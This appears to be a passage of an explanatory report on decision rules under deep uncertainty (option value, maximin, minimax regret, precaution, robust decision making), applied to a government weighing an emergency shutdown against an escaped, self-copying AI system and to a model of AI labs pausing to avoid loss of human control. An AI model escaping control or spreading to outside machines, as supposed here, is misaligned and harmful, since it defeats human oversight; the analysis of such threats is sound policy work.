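In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, the expected loss from rare catastrophes is infinite, so ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits no longer work. He called this the dismal theorem.

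A simple series shows how an expected loss can be infinite. Suppose there is a one in two chance of losing 1,000, a one in four chance of losing 2,000, a one in eight chance of losing 4,000, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 500 to the expected loss, so the total has no limit. If the probability fell by two-thirds at each step instead of by half, the total would be finite, because the probabilities would shrink faster than the losses grow. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when probabilities shrink slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

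In Weitzman's argument, the fat tail comes from not knowing how variable the future is. People have to estimate this from a limited record, which cannot rule out that the true variability is much greater. The result also requires an assumption about how strongly society dislikes risk, as Nordhaus (2010) points out.

Nordhaus had concluded in an earlier paper, *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), that these conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. But he agreed with Weitzman that the choice of probability distribution is important.

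Later, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for fat tails in estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They used three well-known computer models of climate and the economy. Results from two models did not support the theorem, while results from the third supported it if damage in the distant future counted nearly as much as damage today. They also analyzed previously published estimates and found qualified support for the theorem, according to the abstract of *Testing the dismal theorem*. The evidence is therefore mixed even for climate change, where researchers have far more data than for escaped AI systems.

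The theorem would not justify a last resort even if its conditions held. Unless the remedy is certain to work, the expected loss is infinite with or without it, so comparing expected losses cannot show which option is better. The running example avoids this problem by capping the loss at 1,200. Real losses have an upper limit too, but if the tail is fat, the expected loss depends heavily on where the analyst sets that limit. Advisers should therefore report how the recommendation changes when they raise the cap tenfold.

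### What it is worth to keep a choice open

So far we have assumed that the government must choose immediately. If it could learn something by waiting, it should also count the option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until it knows more. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced the idea to environmental economics, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

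Suppose that if the town cuts down its old forest, the cleared land will be worth 100 from next year on. The standing forest is equally likely to be worth 0 or 180, and the town will find out which by next year. The forest is worth 90 on average, so a town that compared only the averages would cut it down now. If the town waits, it can clear the land if the forest turns out to be worth 0 and keep the forest if it is worth 180. The average result is then 140, so the option value is 40. The town should wait unless it would lose more than 40 from a year's delay.

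Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *D* is the future value of developing the land and *K* is the future value of keeping it as it is, the option value is

E[max(*D*, *K*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*K*]),

where E means the average and max means the larger of the two. It can never be negative, because a decision-maker who learns something useless can still do what looked best beforehand. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have simply compared the averages.

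The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, explains that this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Fisher likewise stresses that postponing a decision gains nothing if the wait brings no information. A government would therefore have to ask what it expected to learn by waiting. Investigators might find out within days whether an AI system had copied itself to outside machines, but they might never find out whether it could do serious harm without an internet connection.

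In the running example, suppose a quick test could show whether *e* is 0.9 or 0.1, and the advisers consider the two equally likely. After the second report, the best choice without the test is the full measure, with an expected loss of 600. With the test, the government would use the full measure if *e* was 0.9, for an expected loss of 280, and the partial measure if *e* was 0.1, for an expected loss of 660. The average is 470, so the test reduces the expected loss by 130. Under the first estimates, it would reduce the expected loss by only 15, because the partial measure is already the best choice and the full measure would be only slightly better even if *e* was 0.9.

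Information can do harm, contrary to Fisher's formula. According to *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026), more precise information can make a catastrophe more likely when people's beliefs can trigger an irreversible collapse. In a bank run, for example, accurate news that a bank is weak may lead its customers to withdraw their money and so destroy the bank. The formula assumes that only the decision-maker reacts to the news. In an AI emergency the public and the AI might react too, so a government might need to keep its investigation quiet.

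### Two irreversible losses that pull in opposite directions

The forest is an easy case because waiting leaves everything as it was, but pollution is harder. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) explains that people may want to pollute less today in case the damage turns out to be permanent. They may also want to invest less in pollution controls, in case the equipment turns out to be a waste and they cannot get their money back.

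*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes how a policy's unrecoverable costs and the permanence of environmental damage each distort an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. An analyst who overlooks the unrecoverable costs will recommend the policy too early, because waiting might have shown that it was unnecessary, while one who overlooks the permanence of the damage will recommend it too late. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, in which the damage was permanent but the policy could be reversed at no cost, faster learning was a reason to pollute less at first. When the policy also had unrecoverable costs, faster learning could be a reason to pollute either more or less at first.

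Pindyck modeled a society that can pay a fixed, unrecoverable cost at any time to stop polluting. Pollution builds up, and the harm from each unit changes unpredictably. An ordinary analysis would recommend paying as soon as the expected harm from one more unit of pollution exceeded the cost of preventing it. Pindyck found that society should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times that cost, where γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the harm becomes less predictable. If the interest rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but typically varies by 20% a year, γ is 2, so society should wait until the harm is twice the cost of preventing it. If the harm varies by 40% a year, the factor rises to about 3.7.

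This result does not apply directly to an escaped AI system, because in Pindyck's model society can always adopt the policy later and still stop all new pollution. In an AI emergency, the last resort may become less effective every day and eventually useless.

### How long a government can afford to wait

The running example can include both irreversible losses. Suppose the government can find out for certain whether the threat is real, but by then the efficacy of the full measure will have fallen from *e* to *e*′. It plans to use the measure only if the threat is real. The expected loss of this plan is *p*[200 + 1,000(1 − *e*′)], compared with 200 + 1,000*p*(1 − *e*) for using the measure now. Waiting is better when

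(1 − *p*) · 200 > *p* · 1,000 · (*e* − *e*′).

The left side is the expected harm that the government avoids by not acting on a false alarm. The right side is the expected damage from using a less effective measure against a real threat. Dividing both sides by 1,000*p* gives the largest fall in efficacy that the government can tolerate. The last column of the table shows how long it could wait if efficacy fell by 0.05 a day:

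| *p* | Largest tolerable fall in efficacy | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 9 days |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4 days |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 1 day |

If an investigation would take three days, the government should wait for it at *p* = 0.5 but not at *p* = 0.8. A government that is already fairly sure of the threat has less to gain from confirming it and more to lose from a weaker remedy.

The fall in efficacy has to include the chance that disaster strikes before the investigation is over, since a remedy that comes too late has an efficacy of zero. If that chance is 10% and the measure would otherwise remain as effective as before, *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and at *p* = 0.8 no further fall is tolerable.

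The rule only compares two times for using the full measure. It does not show that the measure is worth using. At *p* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, a fall of 0.47 would leave an efficacy of 0.03, and a measure that costs 200 is not worth using for a 3% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000. At these estimates, using the full measure immediately is not justified either, however far its efficacy would later fall, because its expected loss of 350 is higher than the 300 from doing nothing.

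Real investigations are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the check misses 10% of real threats and wrongly confirms 10% of false ones. At *p* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.5, the largest tolerable fall then drops from 0.05 to less than 0.02, so an unreliable check is hardly worth waiting for when the advisers are already fairly sure. At *p* = 0.5, the same errors reduce the tolerable fall only from 0.20 to 0.17.

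How fast efficacy falls is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and the rate may not be steady. An AI system might make no progress for a week and then reach thousands of new machines in an hour. Advisers could look for events that would cause a sudden drop, such as the AI gaining access to a second cloud provider, and treat those as deadlines. The government might also slow the fall by taking the partial measure while it investigates.

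### When pausing AI development pays

AI companies face a similar timing question when they decide how fast to develop more powerful systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its growing computing power among serving customers, developing stronger AI and safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. The company can pause development to learn more about safety, but the system it already has remains dangerous during the pause.

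The model covers the period from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe might happen, and adds it up over time. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a total of about 1.39. The benefit of a short pause, per month, is

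*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard from the system the company already has. The formula assumes that the company resumes development exactly where it left off. At the start of the 18 months, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117 of hazard.

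The company benefits from learning before it acts at this stage because the current system is fairly safe and nearly all the danger comes later. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power for development moved to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. In the full-speed scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so the company can learn before most of it arrives.

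The benefit of a pause shrinks as development goes on. With safety research at its usual level, a pause starts to increase the risk at about month 16. By then the existing system is very dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. A pause in which all the computing power goes to customers stops reducing the risk about a month earlier, because the company learns more slowly.

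A company might still want to delay its pause if stronger AI made safety research more productive. Gan tested this by letting that productivity triple over the period, but pausing at the start was still best. Waiting helped noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also became obsolete. Under these conditions, which were chosen to favor waiting, the best time to pause was around month 9, but this reduced the probability of catastrophe only from 30% for a pause at the start to 27%.

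The value of a pause depends on whether safety research works. If the research produces no useful knowledge, *m* is zero, and a pause only adds time with a dangerous system. In one version of the model, limits on the computing power for development slow the company by a year. When safety research is useless, these limits raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points.

One exception is that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research is useless, because computing power keeps growing and the company later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. This result deserves little trust because it assumes that faster progress does not make each step disproportionately more dangerous. Gan notes that if it does, the pause could increase the risk instead.

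A rival may also limit how long the company can spend learning. Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both a cap on the monthly hazard, equivalent to about a 5% chance of catastrophe a month, and a delay of no more than 12 months. No policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the model assumes in its central case. At 69% or more, the company can meet them by putting all its computing power into safety for a year, then developing at the original pace while using the spare power for more safety research. At 69%, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. It is unknown whether any policy can meet both limits between 57% and 69%.

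Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so these percentages are useful mainly for showing which quantity to measure. The model also assumes that companies obey the rules and that regulators can measure the hazard, and it treats the rival's progress as a fixed deadline.

A company that pauses development holds back the next dangerous step, while a government that delays an emergency shutdown leaves an escaped AI free to take more steps of its own. The government's position is therefore more like that of Gan's company in month 16 than in month 0, because most of the danger is already present and little time is left to benefit from new knowledge. Time spent researching whether a shutdown would work does much less harm before an escape, when a month's delay does not make the shutdown any less effective.

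## Precaution, worst cases and regret

Several decision rules don't need the single probabilities used to calculate an expected loss. Some compare how badly each option could turn out, and others compare how far each could fall short of the best choice. The precautionary principle, which governments have written into many environmental treaties, is less exact and comes in many versions. In the running example, a government could end up with any of the three options, depending on which of these rules it followed.

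### The worst outcome

The maximin rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of waiting is a loss of 1,000. For the partial measure it is 1,020 and for the full measure 1,200, because either could fail and still do its own harm. A government that followed maximin would therefore wait.

Any chance of failure, however small, is enough to produce this result, which may seem strange for a cautious rule. A measure that cost 1 and stopped a real threat 99 times in 100 would have a worst result of 1,001, so maximin would rule it out too. But if the full measure were certain to work, its worst result would be 200, and the government would have to use it even against a very unlikely threat. Under maximin, raising *e* from 0.01 to 0.99 therefore doesn't change the choice, which reverses only when *e* reaches 1.

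Heal and Millner explain that maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. This is an advantage when the advisers have no idea how likely each outcome is, but when they have some idea, maximin ignores that information. For example, the second report, which raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.8, would not affect the decision.

Maximin's recommendation depends on which outcomes the advisers count as possible. Hopster, a philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, writes that scholars on all sides agree that the threat has to be a realistic possibility and not a far-fetched fantasy. The same limit should apply to the failure of a remedy, which is nearly always a realistic possibility for an untested last resort. Maximin is also no help when the worst outcomes of every option are equally bad. If an unstopped AI system would kill everyone, a failed remedy could hardly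 make things worse, and all three options would tie.

A variant that Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1977 takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes, with the weight reflecting how pessimistic the decision-maker is. Here, waiting has the smallest loss in the worst case and also in the best case, where it loses 0 against 20 and 200 for the other options, so it ranks first whatever the weight.

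Preparing for the worst makes more sense when people can change course later, which a government cannot do after setting off an electromagnetic pulse. Heal and Millner describe a 1997 study by Woodward and Bishop, who ran a climate policy model with a catastrophic scenario and a milder one, and let society revise its policy in 2085. Under maximin, the best plan was to assume the catastrophic scenario at first and relax the policy if the milder one turned out to be true.

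### The worst expected loss

The advisers in the running example know which outcomes are possible, and they also agree that *p* is between 0.05 and 0.9 and that *e* is between 0.1 and 0.9. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule for this kind of situation. The decision-maker calculates the expected result of each option under every probability that fits the evidence, then picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad.

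Only the ends of the two ranges matter for this calculation, because each expected loss rises or falls steadily as *p* or *e* changes. That leaves four combinations:

| *p* | *e* | Wait | Partial measure | Full measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 50 | 60 | 245 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 900 | 740 | 1,010 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 900 | 740 | 290 |

The worst expected loss is 900 for waiting, 740 for the partial measure and 1,010 for the full measure, so the government would take the partial measure. All three occur when *p* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.1, so in this example the rule amounts to an ordinary expected-loss calculation with the most pessimistic defensible estimates.

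The result depends on the lowest defensible value of *e*. If drills and other evidence could raise that value from 0.1 to 0.5, the worst expected loss of the full measure would fall to 650 and the government would use it. The decision switches at 0.4. Arguing that *e* might be as high as 0.95 wouldn't change the decision. This seems a sensible way to treat an untested remedy, because its advocates have to show that it won't work badly.

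The highest defensible value of *p* matters too, since the government would wait if that were below 0.1. How expert opinion is spread within the ranges does not affect the decision. Even if nearly all the experts put *e* at about 0.8, a single defensible estimate of 0.1 would still determine the choice. Heal and Millner call this extreme and ask why a decision-maker should not consider some distributions more plausible than others. A later rule that Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2005 lets the decision-maker give the distributions different weights, but someone then has to choose those weights.

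The partial measure also wins partly because the running example treats its efficacy of 0.2 as known. Stewart (2024) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule turns into maximin when the evidence excludes no probabilities. If *p* and the efficacy of both measures could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected losses would again be 1,000, 1,020 and 1,200, and the government would wait. Very little knowledge is enough to avoid this: if *p* is at most 0.9, the partial measure beats waiting as long as the advisers can be sure that it works a little over 2% of the time.

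Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving extra weight to bad cases. One is a dislike of unknown probabilities, and the other is a desire to avoid bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. A government that disliked only the unknown probabilities should return to expected value once it had measured *p* and *e*, while one that wanted to avoid the worst outcomes should stay cautious. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule fits the first government, because with a single known probability it is the same as expected value.

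### The largest regret

Leonard Savage, whose defense of expected value came up earlier, also introduced the minimax regret rule. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best choice in hindsight. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The calculation here uses expected losses, so "hindsight" means learning the true *p* and *e*, not whether the threat was real.

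In the table above, the full measure is best when *p* and *e* are both 0.9, with an expected loss of 290. The expected loss is 610 higher for waiting and 450 higher for the partial measure, and these are their largest regrets. The full measure does worst when *p* is 0.9 and *e* is 0.1, with an expected loss of 1,010 against 740 for the partial measure, a regret of 270. Since 270 is the smallest of the three largest regrets, the government would use the full measure.

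The government would regret the full measure most if the threat were probably real but the measure hardly worked. Its regret would be smaller if the threat were probably a false alarm: at most 195 when *p* is only 0.05.

With minimax regret, the verdict depends on the highest defensible values:

- If *e* could be no higher than 0.7, the partial and full measures would tie at 270. Any lower limit would favor the partial measure.
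- If *p* could be no higher than 0.6, they would tie at 240, and again a lower limit would favor the partial measure.
- If *e* could be as low as 0, the largest regret of the full measure would rise to 360, which is still less than 450, so the government would still use it.

An official who wants to use the last resort can therefore get that answer by arguing that the remedy might work very well, without showing that it probably will. Anyone who presents a minimax-regret calculation should have to defend the top of the range for *e* in particular.

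Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, discuss a simpler medical version of the same problem. A doctor must choose between watching a patient and giving an aggressive treatment, knowing only that the probability of illness lies in some interval. If the treatment always neutralizes the disease, the doctor minimizes the largest regret by treating whenever the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even probability. The same test works for the running example if we leave out the partial measure and fix *e* at 0.5. The break-even value of *p* is 0.4 and the midpoint of 0.05 and 0.9 is 0.475, so the government acts. If the advisers lower the top of the range to 0.7, the midpoint falls to 0.375 and the government waits, even if nobody's best estimate has changed.

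Regret also depends on which options are being compared. Suppose an adviser finds another remedy that always works but causes a loss of 520. The remedy's largest regret is 470, at *p* = 0.05. Adding it raises the full measure's largest regret to 490, because the remedy does much better than the full measure at *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1. The partial measure's largest regret stays at 450, which is now the lowest. Adding a remedy that the government won't use has therefore changed its choice from the full measure to the partial one.

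Stewart calls it central to consistent choice that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed. Ranking options by regret can violate this condition. Some people accept the violation because regret is about what they could have done instead. It is still awkward in an emergency, when the advisers may have overlooked some options. Neither maximin nor the worst expected loss has this problem, since each option's score depends only on its own results.

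### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before the harm is proved. The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement of 1998 calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, notes that it also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

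Critics object that the weak form of the precautionary principle is true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that the strong form is incoherent, since precautions can do harm too. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection.

Calling the weak precautionary principle trivial is a little unfair in an emergency, because officials may well want to wait for proof, and under the principle a lack of proof is a bad reason to wait. But the principle covers only cost-effective measures, and the advisers would have to go back to *p* and *e* to find out whether the full measure is cost-effective. It also gives no guidance on which of two catastrophes to guard against.

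The incoherence charge is more serious for a last resort. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the strong form, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would require the government to act against an escaped AI system because the system threatens serious harm, but forbid it to shut down the internet for the same reason. Sunstein thinks people often miss the contradiction because they concentrate on one danger at a time. The burden of proof has the same defect. It would fall on the company that wants to run the AI system before an escape, but afterwards it would fall on the government, which would be proposing something dangerous and could not prove that an untested remedy is safe.

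Steel considers several replies to Sunstein and finds most of them inadequate. One is to apply the precautionary principle only to the danger people are currently concerned about. A doctor who gives antibiotics before surgery would then apply it to the risk of infection but not to the risk of resistant bacteria. Steel objects that nothing justifies ignoring a plausible and serious side effect. A second reply requires a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, but the evidence that the remedy is harmful may also meet that minimum.

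A third reply is that the duty not to cause harm is stronger than the duty to prevent it. Steel points out that this counts against regulation, because imposing a rule is itself an action. For a last-resort measure, it would favor waiting, since the government itself would cause the 200 by acting. Some people will accept that, but it is a view about responsibility for harm and has little to do with precaution.

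Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle before any AI system has escaped. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, they argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI because of the possible risk of extinction. Whether or not they are right about the law, regulation is an easier case for precaution than an emergency shutdown, because a government can amend or repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. A duty to reduce the risk also doesn't settle how much harm a government may do to stop an AI system that has already escaped.

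### Narrower versions

Sunstein's own proposal, the anti-catastrophe principle, applies only when some outcomes would be catastrophic and regulators cannot assign probabilities to them. In those cases, regulators should try to eliminate the worst scenario, taking into account the costs and any new dangers this creates. The principle works well if only one option could end in catastrophe. A regulator choosing between an ordinary economic loss and a possible disaster should avoid the disaster. A choice between an escaped AI system and an electromagnetic pulse that might start a nuclear war is much harder, because either could be catastrophic. The regulator would have to judge which is worse, and the principle does not settle the choice if they look about equally bad.

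The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle in a different way. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, defends a core version that amounts to maximin under three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. The people deciding have no reliable information about probabilities.
2. They care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
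3. Some of the possible outcomes are unacceptable.

Gardiner thinks climate change arguably meets all three conditions. For the second, he cites the common view that stabilizing emissions would cost "only" about 2% of world production, which is little compared with a catastrophe.

The running example meets the first and third conditions but seems to fail the second. By using the full measure, the government gives up 200 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000, and a fifth of the possible loss is not a small sacrifice. As Steel describes it, Gardiner's later work also requires that the precaution be certain to prevent the catastrophe. The partial measure requires a small enough sacrifice but usually fails, while the full measure requires too large a sacrifice and might still fail. Gardiner's version therefore gives the government no guidance on what to do.

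Steel mainly objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Suppose a measure always worked and using it meant a loss of 20. Even at the lowest defensible *p*, waiting has an expected loss of 50. Expected value, maximin and minimax regret would all favor the measure, so we can't use the case to decide what to do when these rules disagree. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing from the varied safety practices of navigation that no single rule can capture precaution.

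Steel thinks that proportionality, the idea that the response should match the danger, can answer Sunstein, but that earlier writers left it too vague to do so. For Steel, proportionality includes consistency, which means that a standard that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it. Among the precautions that pass this test, the government should prefer those with less harmful side effects.

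Suppose a standard requires officials to guard against any realistic chance of losing 500 or more. The escaped AI system poses such a chance, so they have to respond. An electromagnetic pulse that could start a nuclear war also poses one, so the standard rules it out. The standard could also rule out counter-AI software that might itself escape. It permits the full measure in the running example, because that measure's own harm is 200.

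This is the first version that can sometimes distinguish between two catastrophes. If investigators have found copies of an AI system in foreign data centers, but the fear that a shutdown would start a war is only speculation, officials can raise the standard of evidence until only the AI threat meets it. They could then recommend the shutdown without contradiction. If the evidence for both catastrophes is equally good, changing the standard will not help, and every effective remedy may fail the test.

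The result also depends on where officials set the threshold for serious harm. If they set it at 150 instead of 500, the full measure would fail. The test doesn't assess whether a remedy works well enough to be worth its cost. Even a full measure with an *e* of 0.1 would pass, although it could never be worth its cost.

### Can precaution be a consistent rule?

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson restated the precautionary principle precisely and proved that it conflicts with other conditions that a good decision rule should meet. Under his simplest version, a decision-maker should prefer whichever of two options is less likely to end in catastrophe, and should be indifferent if both are equally likely to.

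Suppose one plan has a 20% chance of destroying one city and a 10% chance of destroying ten, and a second plan has a 10% chance of destroying one city and a 20% chance of destroying ten. Both have a 30% chance of catastrophe, so the rule treats them as equal, but people should prefer the first because it is less likely to destroy ten cities. Stewart proved that a conflict of this kind remains even if the decision-maker cannot compare every pair of options or say which of any two events is more likely. The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to drop the requirement that people be indifferent between plans with the same chance of catastrophe.

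Peterson's weaker version is harder to reject. It rules out an option only if that option is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad catastrophe and the chances are not negligible. Peterson showed that this version conflicts with some ordinary ideas about trade-offs, such as that a large enough benefit can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

Steel replied that in many real cases people have only rough categories, such as "some evidence" and "strong evidence", so it makes no sense to ask what benefit would exactly balance an increase in risk. Boyer-Kassem (2017) argued in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that Peterson wrongly assumes people can measure catastrophes and ordinary benefits on the same scale.

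Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, rebuilt the argument so that it doesn't require a benefit to exactly balance an increase in risk, only that some benefit at least makes up for some increase. He argues that most people seem to accept this, since they support AI research for its benefits even though it plausibly adds to the risk of catastrophe.

The principle can produce circular preferences when small increases in risk add up. Suppose officials deciding when to order a shutdown apply the principle only when two options differ by at least 5 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe. Each hour of delay adds 1 point to the risk but avoids enough disruption to be worth it, so they prefer waiting one hour to acting now, two hours to one, and so on up to ten. But a ten-hour delay adds 10 points, so the principle requires them to prefer acting now to waiting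 ten hours. This violates transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

Officials could avoid the circle by ignoring any chance of catastrophe below a fixed threshold and applying the principle above it, but Stefánsson shows that they could then no longer judge measures one at a time. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and ten agencies each propose a useful measure with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each proposal is acceptable alone, but together they have an almost 5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The government would therefore have to evaluate together all the measures it will ever consider, which Stefánsson says is not feasible.

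Stewart weakened the assumption about trade-offs even further. The conflict with Peterson's rule arises if there is just one pair of options in which the sufficiently more dangerous one is still acceptable. This result is close to a contradiction, since the rule forbids exactly what the assumption allows. It is useful because it shows that a defender of the rule must hold that no benefit could justify such an increase in risk, which few people believe.

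These arguments do not refute every form of precaution. Stefánsson's results do not apply when nobody can judge which of two outcomes is more likely, though he thinks people are almost never that ignorant. He reports that Steel takes the results to show which conditions a defender of precaution has to reject. Some writers avoid the problem by not treating precaution as a rule for choosing between options. Sprenger, for instance, would allow a hazardous activity only if several models built in different ways agreed that the hazard might be negligible.

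In the running example, a rule about the chance of catastrophe does give an answer, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose that any loss of 1,000 or more counts and officials treat all such losses as equally bad. Under the first estimates, the chance of catastrophe is 30% if the government waits, 24% with the partial measure and 15% with the full measure. If a difference of 9 percentage points is large enough to decide the choice, the government should use the full measure, even though it has the highest expected loss. But if a loss of 200 already counts as a catastrophe, the full measure is certain to cause one, so the rule forbids it.

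Stewart suggests combining trade-offs and precaution by applying them in turn. The government would first keep only the options that are best under at least one defensible estimate, then choose the one with the smallest worst expected loss. All three options in the running example survive the first step, so the government would take the partial measure. The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors put avoiding catastrophe first and then use expected value. If only losses of 1,000 or more are catastrophes, their order favors the full measure under the first estimates. The advantage of Stewart's order is that a remedy must pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits under at least one defensible estimate, but this test is easy to pass when the ranges are this wide.

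### Making room for the unforeseen

All of these calculations leave out whatever nobody has thought of. In November 2026, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski proposed a way to include it. Decision theory normally treats each state of the world as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. They also add a residual state for everything not on the list.

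Degrees of membership, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1, so an adviser can change the degree of one state and leave the rest alone. To use the degrees with minimax regret, the decision-maker multiplies the regret in each state by that state's degree.

For example, suppose the four combinations in the table above are the only states, and the advisers find it hard to believe that *p* and *e* could both be 0.9. If they give that combination a degree of 0.5 and the others a degree of 1, the largest weighted regret of the partial measure falls from 450 to 225. The largest for the full measure stays at 270, so the government would now choose the partial measure. The method thus reduces one of the main weaknesses of minimax regret, its dependence on the exact ends of the ranges.

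Dominitz and Manski found that weighting also works for expected value but not reliably for maximin. If all the outcomes have positive welfare, multiplying by a degree of 0 gives every option a score of 0 in an impossible state. That state then becomes the worst case for every option, so they all tie.

Nobody can calculate the regret in the residual state, because nobody knows what would happen there. Dominitz and Manski only set limits on how much better or worse one option could do than another. They describe the precautionary principle as a special case in which one option looks better in the known states but could bring harmful surprises, while the other is safe. The decision-maker should choose the safe option if the size of the possible surprise, multiplied by the degree of the residual state, is large enough.

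This comparison covers the two measures but not waiting, with a degree of 1 for the known states and 0.1 for the residual state. The full measure has the smaller regret in the known states, 270 against 450. However, an unforeseen side effect could make it worse than the partial measure. If the difference is more than 4,500, the government should switch to the partial measure, because a tenth of the difference would then exceed the partial measure's regret of 450. In the running example, 4,500 is four and a half times the loss from an unstopped threat. An internet shutdown probably could not do that much unforeseen damage, but an electromagnetic pulse that led to a nuclear war might.

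But no option is safe in an emergency, because the AI system could also do something nobody has foreseen, and the partial measure would usually leave it free to do so. If the unforeseen harm from the remedy could reach 5,000 and the unforeseen harm from the AI could reach 6,000, the weighted regrets would be 500 for the full measure and 600 for the partial measure, and the government should use the full measure. If the two amounts were reversed, it should use the partial measure.

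A government can therefore use this version of precaution to decide which catastrophe to guard against, but only after someone has estimated how bad the surprises on each side could be. The advisers might reasonably argue, for instance, that a shutdown of a few hours has less room for surprises than one of several months, but they would find it much harder to set a limit on what a capable AI system might do. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to give the residual state a number, and they plan to test whether real decision-makers find the idea useful.

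## Finding a choice that holds up across many futures

The rules so far each pick the option with the best score, which often depends on one doubtful number, such as the highest defensible value of *e*. Another approach is to look for a robust option, which gives acceptable results under many assumptions even if it is seldom the best. There are two main methods. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed robust decision making (RDM), in which analysts test each option against a very large number of possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably in most of them. Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory, in which analysts start from a best estimate and work out how wrong it could be before the result became unacceptable.

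### Testing options before agreeing on the odds

In most policy analysis, officials first agree on assumptions about how likely each future is, and analysts then calculate which option is best. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank paper, recommends the opposite order when people can't agree. Analysts first test the options under everyone's assumptions, and officials then try to agree on a decision. This could suit a government whose agencies disagree about whether an AI system has escaped, because each agency can see how an option would turn out if its own view was wrong. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim of robust decision making (RDM) as improving decisions rather than predictions.

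An RDM study goes through four steps:

1. Officials and analysts frame the choice. They list the goals, the options and the uncertain quantities, and build a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each option through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain quantities.
3. They look for the conditions under which an option fails to meet the goals.
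4. Officials weigh the options against each other or suggest new ones that avoid the failures. New options go through the same tests, and the process continues until officials agree.

Kalra and colleagues describe how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used the method. The agency wanted a long-term plan with a low total cost, including the cost of importing water during shortages. Projections from 21 climate models ranged from 19% less winter rain and snow to 8% more. Analysts tested the existing plan in 200 futures and found it unacceptably expensive in 120 of them. It did worst when the climate was drier, imported water was harder to get and less water seeped into the ground.

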